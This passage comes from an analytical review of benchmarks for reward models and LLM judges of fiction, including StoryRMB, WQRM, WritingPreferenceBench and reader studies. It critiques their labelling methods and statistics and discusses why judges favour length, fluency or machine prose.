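The procedure first looks for the dimension on which the chosen story has the largest lead over the average rejected story. Here that is creativity, but its lead is only 0.33 larger than coherence's, and differences of up to 0.5 count as a tie. The procedure then compares the leads over the best rejected story and selects coherence. If those leads had also tied, it would have chosen the dimension on which the rejected stories' scores varied least, and if that had not settled it, it would have followed a fixed order.

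"Creativity accuracy" is accuracy on the 292 cases where the LLMs' scores set the chosen story apart most clearly on creativity. No person decided what made the chosen story better. Coherence has 265 cases, fluency 225, characterization 215 and relevance 136. The sampling error for relevance is about eight points either way, so small differences in relevance accuracy mean little.

The labels are even harder to interpret when the chosen story is human-written. The procedure needs the LLMs' scores for the chosen story, so they must have scored the human stories too, although the appendix says that they ranked only the machine stories in these cases. If the LLMs scored a human story below the machine stories on every dimension, the procedure would still label the case with the dimension on which the human story trailed least. That label could be "creativity" even though the LLMs considered the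 human story less creative than the machine ones.

### How existing models score

Xia and colleagues tested eight scalar reward models and five general-purpose LLMs, all from 2024 or 2025:

| Model | Kind | All cases | Creativity cases | Fluency cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% | 63.7% | 73.3% |
| Grok-3 | LLM judge | 62.4% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 56.8% | 51.7% | 64.4% |
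| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 53.5% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | Scalar | 49.7% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) | Scalar | 32.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 31.1% | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 31.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LLM judge | 24.3% | 30.5% | 16.9% |
| WQRM | Scalar | 24.0% | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | Scalar | 21.3% | 25.1% | 17.3% |
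| InternLM2-Reward 7B | Scalar | 18.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| QRM (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 14.9% | 17.9% | 13.3% |

The sampling error for all cases is nearly three points either way. The large LLM judges clearly do better than most of the scalar models, which were trained on general assistant tasks. Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 story pairs, and its better version reaches 75.0%. No developer seems to have published a StoryRMB score for a model released in 2026, so the table doesn't show how current frontier models perform.

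GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote many of the stories. An LLM judge that tends to prefer its own stories will be more accurate when its own story is the correct answer and less accurate when another is, so its score depends partly on how well it writes. Xia and colleagues do not report how often each writer's story won, which would help to separate judging ability from writing quality.

Eight of the 13 models do best on the fluency cases. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond more to surface polish than to a story's deeper qualities. The result could equally come from how the sets were made. An LLM judge may find the fluency cases easy because other LLMs chose them for a visible difference in fluency.

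Five models score below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and WQRM, at about 24%, are within sampling error of guessing. The two InternLM2 models and QRM are clearly below it, so they must systematically prefer stories that the benchmark rejects. The human-story cases could explain this, because a model that never picked the human story and guessed on the 624 machine-only cases would get 156 of the 1,133 cases right, or 13.8%, close to QRM's 14.9%. Xia and colleagues find that existing models are much less accurate when the human story is the answer.

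Conversely, a model that picked the human story whenever there was one, and guessed when all four stories came from machines, would get 509 + 156 = 665 cases right, or 58.7%. That is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any judgement of quality. A middling or even fairly good StoryRMB score is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for the human-story and machine-only cases.

### A scoring method that matches 94% of one set of labels

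Xia and colleagues tested StoryRMB with a scoring method from *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024). An LLM rates one story at a time from 1 to 5 on criteria such as coherence, empathy, surprise and engagement. They then picked the story with the highest score. This matched the story labelled as chosen in 94% of the machine-only cases and 54% of the human-story cases. They concluded that the method works well for judging machine-written stories.

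Over all 1,133 cases, those two figures combine to about 76%. The method beats GPT-4o's 66.3%, which Xia and colleagues present as the best result of any existing model. Rating stories one at a time on several criteria may simply get better results from an LLM than whatever instructions GPT-4o received.

The 94% is weak evidence that the method matches human taste. LLM scores had proposed the label in 394 of the 624 machine-only cases, so we would expect another LLM's scores to agree with most of those labels. Chhun and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between LLM and human ratings of individual stories, but very high correlations between LLM and human average ratings of whole story-writing systems. The method could therefore do well on StoryRMB by mostly recognising the better writer, if one or two of the four writers usually produced the best story.

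The figures also suggest how well the method did on the 230 cases that people ranked. If the 94% covers all 624 machine-only cases, the method missed about 37. Even if all 37 were among those 230, it picked the same story as the annotators in 193, or 84%. That is very high for cases that went to people because four LLMs disagreed. Some of them may have been easy, since LLMs can fail the tau test while all putting the same story first, as in case 2 above. Or the annotators may have seen the LLMs' scores, which the paper does not rule out.

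The 54% also has two possible explanations. LLM scoring may undervalue human writing, which is how Xia and colleagues explain the similar failures of reward models. Or the labels may overvalue it, because the researchers assumed that the human story was best and had annotators confirm it. Blind rankings of all four stories in the human-story cases would distinguish these explanations, but Xia and colleagues did not collect them. They also do not report each model's accuracy on the 230 machine-only cases that people ranked, which would be the most informative figure for the machine-only cases.

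## What do ratings by trained annotators and professional writers show?

Some groups have paid professional writers or trained annotators to judge texts directly. Screenwriters, for example, supplied labels for Alibaba's *Rewarding Creativity* model. By contrast, Reddit's voters were not asked to compare two stories, and StoryRMB's annotators mostly checked an answer that the researchers or four LLMs had proposed. Direct judgements are expensive, and each group's way of saving money affects what its benchmark measures.

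### Expert tests of whole stories

An early study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), compared 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each model wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Eight creative-writing experts helped draw up 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, such as whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and trained writers, applied the tests to the 48 stories. Three of them read each story without knowing who wrote it.

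The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. When the same three LLMs applied the tests, their agreement with the majority of experts was no better than chance, with average kappas between −0.01 and 0.04.

The experts agreed moderately on single tests (a kappa of 0.41) and better on the number of tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69), but the large gaps between the sources could account for that correlation. An average *New Yorker* story passed 11.9 tests, while the three LLMs' stories passed 4.2, 3.9 and 1.2. Gaps that wide would produce a correlation of 0.69 even if the experts' totals for stories from the same source varied at random, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 tests. The study is therefore good evidence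 that experts can tell a *New Yorker* story from a 2023 chatbot's, but much weaker evidence that they agree on which of two similar drafts is better, which is what a reward model has to predict.

Each assessment took an expert about half an hour and cost $20. StoryReward's training set has 100,000 pairs of stories, so having one expert assess both stories in every pair would cost $4 million at that price.

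### Preferences inferred from edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) took expert preferences from an earlier project, in which trained writers edited 1,282 paragraphs written by LLMs and scored each from 1 to 10 before and after. Each edit implies a preference, since the writer presumably thought the new version was better. In one pair, the draft compares a mother's recovery from grief to "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter", while in the edited version she simply emerges from her grief.

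The two versions share their content and most of their words, so the pair isolates prose quality better than two unrelated texts would. But the rejected version is always entirely machine-written and the chosen one is always edited by a human, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise human editing instead of good writing. The paragraphs are also only 150 to 400 words long, and some are non-fiction, so a model can't learn about plot from them.

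Chakrabarty and colleagues trained several Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on 1,000 of these pairs. The best one was trained on both the preferences and the scores, and uses ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that processes text but does not generate it. It reached 74.3% on their Writing Quality benchmark, compared with 70.2% for the best version built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

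The benchmark combines five datasets. Chakrabarty and colleagues count 4,729 judgements, but four of the datasets contain every pair twice, once in each order, so there are 3,344 different pairs. The table compares WQRM with two LLM judges and with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the label | WQRM | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
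| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | Researchers presumed a published author better than an AI imitation | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | 72 | Experts ranked the stories | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test set | 603 | Professional writers ranked drafts and edits | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | 150 | Researchers presumed a famous author better than a student imitator | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
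| LM Arena | 1,959 | Users of a chatbot comparison site voted | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues list the first four as expert judgements, but nobody compared the texts in Synthetic Mirror or Style Mimic. It is reasonable to presume that readers would prefer the famous authors' writing, though some would not.

WQRM's 74.3% is the average of five equally weighted scores. Without Synthetic Mirror, its average falls to 67.9%, compared with 63.5% for o3 and 56.2% for Pangram. A detector of human writing can score 100% on Synthetic Mirror without judging quality, so WQRM's near-perfect score there is weak evidence that it can judge quality. Style Mimic is a better test because humans wrote both texts. WQRM scores 67.3% on it, clearly above chance, so it has learned more than how to recognise human authors. On LM Arena,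 where ordinary users chose between the texts, it does no better than chance. Of these datasets, Li and colleagues include only the LM Arena pairs among the seven tests in their EnGRICH paper, so their averages don't reflect the judgement of professional writers.

As judges on LAMP, GPT-4o and o3 score well below 50%, so they tend to choose the version that professional writers ranked lower.

The benchmark also includes story pairs from *Art or Artifice?*. GPT-4o agrees with the experts' rankings on 56.2% of them, and o3, a 2025 model, on 85.4%. The task is easier than in 2023, when agreement was near zero, because the judge now picks the better of two stories instead of answering 14 questions about one. Half of the 72 pairs also set a *New Yorker* story against a machine-written one. A detector that always picked the human story would be right on nearly all of those 36 pairs and, by guessing,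 on half of the rest. It would score nearly 75%, close to Pangram's 72.6% and only seven or eight pairs below o3. The machine stories also date from 2023, and experts may find current models' stories harder to rank.

### Nine writers check the reward model

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B drafted 100 texts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Models trained to imitate the writers' edits then produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and WQRM scored them all. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading US creative-writing programs, ranked three versions of each text: the draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set.

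The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26 (lower is better). Editing alone therefore improved the average rank by 0.17, and choosing among the edits with WQRM improved it by a further 0.51. The writers' preferences matched the scores in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. The size of the gap is therefore a usable guide to how far to trust WQRM's ranking. Agreement was strongest for fiction, which made up most of the training data.

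This is better evidence than the 74.3% figure because the writers compared all the texts themselves. It supports using WQRM to choose among edits of one paragraph, but it doesn't show much about how well WQRM chooses among whole stories. On StoryRMB, which tests that, WQRM scores 24.0%, no better than guessing.

That failure is surprising, because WQRM almost always scores a human paragraph above an AI imitation in Synthetic Mirror, and doing the same on StoryRMB would put its accuracy well above chance. WQRM may be responding to the polish of trained writers. The human authors in Synthetic Mirror are prize-winners such as Alice Munro, whereas those in StoryRMB are forum users.

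Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained WQRM with 180 paragraphs of published human writing, because the original had been trained only on AI drafts and edits of them. They gave paragraphs by award-winning authors a score of 10 and those by creative-writing students 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, against 4.8 to 6.6 for LLMs given short prompts. The researchers read this as evidence that LLMs still write far worse than trained writers. That conclusion may be right, but the model's scores partly reflect the scores the researchers assigned for training.

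### WritingPreferenceBench

For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li and colleagues hired 11 annotators through a professional service, trained them for eight hours and had them score machine-written texts. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, and the open-source community M-A-P released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

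Two creative-writing instructors outlined the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. Twenty LLMs then wrote five answers to each. The prompts cover 51 categories in eight genres, including résumés, slogans, product reviews and poems. Fiction, the largest genre, accounts for less than a third of the pairs.

Ying and colleagues wanted to test taste separately from error detection. An automatic filter therefore removed about 15% of the answers for factual inconsistencies, serious grammatical errors or violations of the prompt. Annotators then scored the remaining answers:

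- **3:** creative, with a style of its own, and good enough to publish.
- **2:** competent and complete, but predictable.
- **1:** formulaic, with significant faults.
- **0:** incoherent or off-topic.

A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no confounding factor, such as a large difference in length.

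The agreement rule is weaker than it sounds, because two of the three annotators must agree whenever all three have a preference. It can exclude a pair only if at least one annotator rates the two texts equally. If the three give one text 3, 3 and 2 and the other 1, 1 and 3, the averages are 2.67 and 1.67. The pair would pass if the one-point gap refers to averages, although one annotator preferred the losing text. Ying and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at the end of training but do not report it, so readers cannot tell how many labels rest on a 2–1 split.

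The ratings also don't fully separate taste from error. The rejected texts average 1.6 in English and 1.1 in Chinese, and the rubric gives a 1 to texts with awkward word choice, a rigid template or the wrong language. Other instructions told annotators to consider grammar, adherence to the prompt and, for non-fiction, factual accuracy. Many rejected texts therefore probably have plain faults, which makes reward models' poor scores harder to attribute to differences of taste.

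Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but their own statistics contradict this:

| Length in words | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, chosen | 1,450 | 1,802 | 962 |
| English, rejected | 840 | 593 | 792 |
| Chinese, chosen | 1,874 | 1,968 | 1,341 |
| Chinese, rejected | 1,458 | 1,311 | 1,219 |

In the English pairs, the chosen text is on average 610 words longer than the rejected one. Chosen texts also vary three times as much in length as rejected ones. Ying and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign of creativity, reasoning that formulaic texts resemble one another while good ones vary in length. A simpler possibility is that annotators liked some very long answers. Ying and colleagues do not report how often annotators chose the longer text, so it is unclear how well a model could predict their choices from length alone.

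### Do generative reward models really reach 81.8%?

Four scalar reward models average 52.7% accuracy over both languages, and 14 LLM judges average 53.9%. Ying and colleagues call both results statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They contrast these results with 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models that reason before judging, and conclude that judging taste may require such reasoning. The project website for *Beyond Correctness* also presents 81.8% as the result for generative models as a group.

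The 81.8% is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two generative models score 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while one scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores 62.6%. Without the top model, the large gap between generative and scalar models disappears.

A later test did not reproduce the top score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the same model on the English pairs and got 59.8%, 22 points lower. They were promoting a rival model, which came first with 63.2%, so they had no incentive to get a high score from this one. But they also re-ran one of the other generative models and got 57.4%, within a point of the original 56.8%, so their set-up does not seem to lower such models' scores in general. They do not comment on the 22-point difference.

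The original score for English scripts, 85.9%, is also odd. Nearly all the other models' script scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 23, but 85.9% does not, since 19 correct answers give 82.6% and 20 give 87.0%.

The order of the texts may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed the same model's accuracy by 4.6 points on average across six other tests, and by 11.9 points on one of them. Ying and colleagues do not mention swapping the order, but an effect of that size probably doesn't explain all 22 points. Until the full difference is explained, 60% is the safer estimate.

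The results for scalar models contain a second error. The English scores of Nvidia's AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) are identical in seven of eight genres, and in the eighth AceMath has 48.0% and Skywork 49.0%. Two models from different companies would not match this closely by chance. Only the 49.0% fits the reported average of 46.8%, so the AceMath row is probably a faulty copy of the Skywork row. This also undermines the claim that larger scalar models do no better, which is partly based on comparing these two.

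Scores also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro 68.7%. With 1,200 English pairs, sampling error is about three points either way, so all three did far better than guessing. Gemini and Doubao also wrote some of the texts, which may have affected their scores, as with the judges on StoryRMB.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, offers some evidence against the advantage of generative models. On its writing tasks, the scalar model Skywork-V2-Qwen3 scores 67.7%, and the Generative Verifier, a generative model, scores 62.4%. These tasks test stylistic preferences in general, not preferences about stories.

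### How much of the "genre instability" is chance?

Ying and colleagues emphasize that models perform unevenly across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 92%. They conclude that models have learned brittle rules for each genre instead of general principles of good writing.

The paper doesn't list the number of pairs per genre, but it can be worked out from the percentages. Scores of 18.2%, 27.3%, 54.5% and 81.8% for Chinese poetry are 2, 3, 6 and 9 correct answers out of 11. Chinese scripts also have 11 pairs, and Chinese role-playing has 13. In English, poetry has 25 pairs, scripts 23 and role-playing 29. The Chinese counts conflict with the paper's statement that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language.

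With so few pairs, scores vary widely by chance. The standard deviation of a score on n pairs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy. For p = 0.5 it is 15 points on 11 pairs, 10 points on 25 pairs, and under 3 points on the 345 English fiction pairs. If a model were equally accurate in all eight genres, chance alone would give its genre scores a standard deviation of about 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese. The seven reward models' reported standard deviations average 9.2 in English and 10.5 in Chinese. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so chance explains about half of the English variance and most of the Chinese.

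The most extreme scores may be due to chance. Random guessing on 11 pairs would get at most 2 or at least 9 right 6.5% of the time. The 21 models have 42 scores for Chinese poetry and scripts, so guessing would produce about three scores that extreme, and there are four.

Some differences are real, however. Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) scores 59.6% on non-fiction but only 33.9% on English fiction, six standard errors below chance, which means it tends to give higher ratings to the stories that annotators liked less.

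### The results for fiction

Fiction has enough pairs to be informative, with a sampling error of about five points either way in English and seven in Chinese. This selection leaves out the doubtful AceMath results:

| Model | Kind | English, all genres | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, original run | Generative | 81.8% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, run by Xu and colleagues | Generative | 59.8% | 60.0% | Not reported |
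| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 65.7% | 80.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 62.9% | 55.9% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 58.6% | 71.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | LLM judge | 61.0% | 60.1% | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 53.1% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 49.3% | 40.8% | 61.6% |
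| o3, high reasoning effort | LLM judge | 48.1% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) | Scalar | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.3% |

Excluding the disputed run, the best evaluators pick the annotators' choice in about two thirds of English fiction pairs and four fifths of Chinese ones. On average, the 14 LLM judges agree with the annotators on 53.2% of English fiction pairs and 65.7% of Chinese fiction pairs. Each judge does better on Chinese fiction than on all Chinese pairs, where the average is 52.0%. Ying and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and their headline average of 53.9% understates how well LLMs judge Chinese stories.

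Newer models do not clearly do better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 263 of these pairs from all genres and both languages. Qwen3-32B came first with 63.9%, GLM-5.1 scored 59.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. The sampling error is about plus or minus six points, and the judges included no Claude or Gemini model. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% and hardly changed the others.

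When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of the texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed which text it preferred on 62% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. Each of these pairs counts as half right, so DeepSeek's overall score of 58.4% implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where its preference stayed the same. Some of its low score therefore comes from favoring one position, and the rest from disagreeing with the annotators about the writing.

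## Why do reward models misjudge stories?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why reward models and LLM judges misjudge stories. The models may prefer machine-written prose, respond to surface features such as fluency and length, look for faults instead of judging how enjoyable a story is, or score stories the way they were trained to score general chat. Interventions, in which researchers change the training data or the stories and measure how the verdicts change, give the strongest evidence for a cause. The clearest intervention evidence so far concerns length. Other interventions address machine-written prose, tension and chat training, but most of them changed several things at once. The evidence for the enjoyment explanation comes mainly from comparing scores.

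### Do the models prefer machine-written prose?

Existing reward models are less accurate on StoryRMB's human-story cases, which Xia and colleagues attribute to a preference for machine-written text. But the annotators did not judge those cases blind, so the same gap could appear if they overrated the forum writers' stories. A fairer test would use readers who don't know who wrote each story.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, ran such a test in August 2026. They took 100 forum stories from the dataset of Fan and colleagues and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. A group of 115 readers and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing the authors. The table has six of the dimensions:

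| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | LLM: human stories | LLM: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' ratings differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favor of the AI stories. The LLM rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them.

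Both the LLM and the readers rated the AI stories higher overall, by an average of 0.40 points across the 11 dimensions for the LLM and 0.14 for the readers. The readers gave the AI stories higher averages on every dimension except surprise. On creativity, the leads were almost identical, at 0.10 for the LLM and 0.11 for the readers. The LLM's lead on creativity is statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied.

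The near-tie between human and AI stories in the readers' ratings is also less certain than it looks. Each story had about 2.2 ratings on average, and the human and AI stories were written from different premises. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who chose Italian read machine-written prose in both groups, which could hide a real difference. Tutone and colleagues do not break the ratings down by language.

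Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with StoryRMB's labels. Its annotators confirmed the forum story as the best of four in 85% of cases, while Tutone and colleagues' readers, who did not know who wrote each story, rated stories from the same forum slightly below AI stories. Some of the apparent bias in reward models may be a fair prediction of ordinary readers' taste.

An LLM may favor machine-written prose because it can predict that text easily and scores predictable text as better. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each next word. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge gave lower-perplexity stories higher scores on all 11 dimensions. The link was strongest for novelty and originality, so the judge tended to rate more predictable stories as more original.

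Later work counts against the idea that judges prefer familiar text. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by models that answer directly. A panel of LLM judges preferred the reasoning models' stories 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. Between DeepSeek's two models, people leaned towards the non-reasoning V3, but the panel chose the reasoning model R1 95.0% of the time. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, which means the panel favored the text that was less predictable to that judge. A general preference for machine prose can't explain the result either, because both stories in each pair were machine-written. The panel had agreed well with people on earlier stories, which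 suggests that agreement on one generation of models does not carry over to the next.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested the familiarity explanation by comparing judges at different stages of training, starting from base models that can only continue a text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made the models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences as judges towards predictable writing. The researchers held length fixed and had each judge compare only stories from the other model family. To make sure the judges' preferences were meaningful, they also checked that each judge could tell an intact story from a ruined one, such as the same words in random order. Although the stories were at most 220 tokens long and answered only ten prompts, the study tested the explanation directly and found little support for it.

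The training pairs affect how a reward model treats human stories. Xia and colleagues first trained their own model on pairs whose chosen side was the human original, and it scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect it learned superficial differences between human and machine text. But a model that simply recognized human stories would have scored about 59%, so whatever cue their model learned apparently didn't work on StoryRMB's stories.

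They then replaced some of those pairs with ones in which LLMs wrote both continuations, and the chosen continuation came from an LLM that had seen the human text. About 30,000 pairs of a human story and a machine rewrite remained. The resulting StoryReward models did better than existing ones on cases with a human story but worse on machine-only cases. The preference for machine prose therefore depends on training and isn't inherent to language models. The experiment doesn't establish that StoryReward judges human stories better, since a stronger preference for human text would produce the same pattern.

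### Fluency, length and other surface cues

Existing models do best on the StoryRMB cases where fluency sets the chosen story apart. The 13 models that Xia and colleagues tested average 40.7% accuracy on fluency cases, 37.3% on creativity cases and 34.5% on characterization cases. Ten of the 13 do worse on characterization than on fluency. The better StoryReward model, by contrast, is more accurate on creativity (78.8%) than on fluency (74.2%).

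This pattern is weak evidence of a fluency bias. All 13 models judged the same cases, so if the 225 fluency cases happen to be easier, every model will score higher on them. The six-point gap between fluency and characterization is also within the sampling error of a single model's score on sets of this size.

Xia and colleagues also measured how much sentence length varies in the stories each reward model picks. They used kurtosis, which is high when a story has some extremely short or long sentences among more ordinary ones, as human writing typically does. The correct choices in StoryRMB average 0.90, while the better StoryReward model's picks average 1.01, so the model may treat uneven sentence lengths as a sign of quality. Even its correct picks average 1.00, which means it is right more often when the best story has uneven sentence lengths.

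Among the other models, matching the benchmark's kurtosis has little to do with accuracy. QRM's picks have almost the same kurtosis as the chosen stories, but QRM is the least accurate of the 13 models. ArmoRM, the most accurate of the existing scalar models, picks stories whose kurtosis is 24% lower than that of the chosen stories. Changing only the sentence lengths in stories would test whether any of these models responds to the cue itself.

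For length, Fein and colleagues did change the training data. They trained reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on differently filtered versions of the Reddit data. One version had 1.03 million pairs that followed the rules on posting time and vote gap but were not balanced for length. The model trained on it levelled off at 70% on the LitBench test set, below the same model trained on the 43,827 fully filtered pairs, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

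The larger set also lacked some of the other filters, so the lower accuracy has several possible causes. An obvious cause of the preference for length is that longer stories win about 65% of pairs before balancing, so a reward model can learn a length bias from honest votes.

LLM judges not trained on preference pairs may use a similar shortcut. In Tutone and colleagues' data, the LLM's creativity scores followed its scores for elaboration, meaning richness of detail, more closely than any other dimension, and had no link with surprise. The readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. On the human stories alone, the LLM's ranking agreed best with the readers' on elaboration, with a Kendall correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Two ratings per story make the readers' averages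 noisy, which lowers all these figures, but noise alone would not explain why the judge does best on the dimension closest to length and detail.

### Correct stories that nobody enjoys

A story can be free of errors and still bore its readers. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from LitBench and found occasional grammatical errors and incoherence in the losing stories, but these flaws were not typical of them. One losing science-fiction story had too many characters for its length, among them a soldier with a chip and a shape-shifting monster, and kept changing its point of view. A winning story had a tyrant queen who overcomes her opponents with absurd politeness.

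The researchers were looking for reasons why stories win, so they probably knew the outcomes as they read, and it is easy to find a story charming when you know it is popular. Incoherent losers are also scarce partly because every losing story needed at least 10 votes to be in the benchmark, and readers rarely give that many to a story that makes no sense. A model that is good at spotting errors therefore has few chances to use that skill on LitBench. This fits the result from StoryER's forum pairs, where the coherence metric UNION did no better than guessing.

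Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, compared people's ratings of interactive stories with those of LLM judges. In their system, a language model runs a story based on a mood or problem that the user describes. Twelve people each played several 20-minute episodes, producing 80 ratings in all, and three LLM judges rated transcripts. The judges' scores were fairly close to people's on relevance and coherence. People gave higher scores than the judges on satisfaction, and especially on whether they would use the system again. Huang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are better at recognizing a plausible story than one that felt worth continuing.

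The comparison is too loose to support that conclusion. It measures how generously the raters scored, and a judge could score every episode a point too low and still rank them all correctly. The three judges themselves differ by up to 1.6 points in their average scores. The question about using the system again, which has the most consistent gap, used a three-point scale for people and a five-point scale for the judges. The people had also played the episodes, with stories built around their own problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that a surprise means more to a player who helped bring it about than to a judge reading a transcript.

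Their close reading of failed episodes reveals more about the difference itself. Even weak episodes were usually grammatical and consistent. In one, a simulated doctoral student said she was paralyzed by shame about her dissertation, and the story soon turned her shame into a task-management problem. Such a scene contains no errors, but it misses what the user wanted.

These findings make it plausible that judges track correctness better than enjoyment, but none of them comes from an intervention. Researchers could test the claim by adding errors to one copy of a story, removing the surprise from another, and checking whether models penalize each change as much as people do.

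### Plot structure and tension

Models are likely to misjudge plot because judging it requires following the whole story. Fein and colleagues found that LLM judges were right 14.8% more often when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other topics made little difference. This is only a correlation, and pairs with an obvious difference in plot may be both easier to judge and more likely to prompt comments about plot.

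*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures narrative tension, one aspect of plot, without preference labels. It treats a story as tense if its ending stays uncertain. After nearly every sentence, the model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and predicts the ending 100 times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with what follows. The miss rate at each point is the share of predictions that fail, and the story's score is the average miss rate over all points. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a husband walks a dinner guest home and goes up to her small apartment. The miss rate is still 45% when 91% of the story has been told.

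Sui and colleagues compared the miss rate with the scores of a widely used creative-writing benchmark, EQ-Bench, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rates stories on 22 criteria:

| Stories | LLM judge's score (0–100) | Miss rate, whole story | Miss rate, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* fiction | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateur, curated | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur, uncurated | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
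| Ten top-ranked LLMs | 81.9 | 63.0% | 21.5% |

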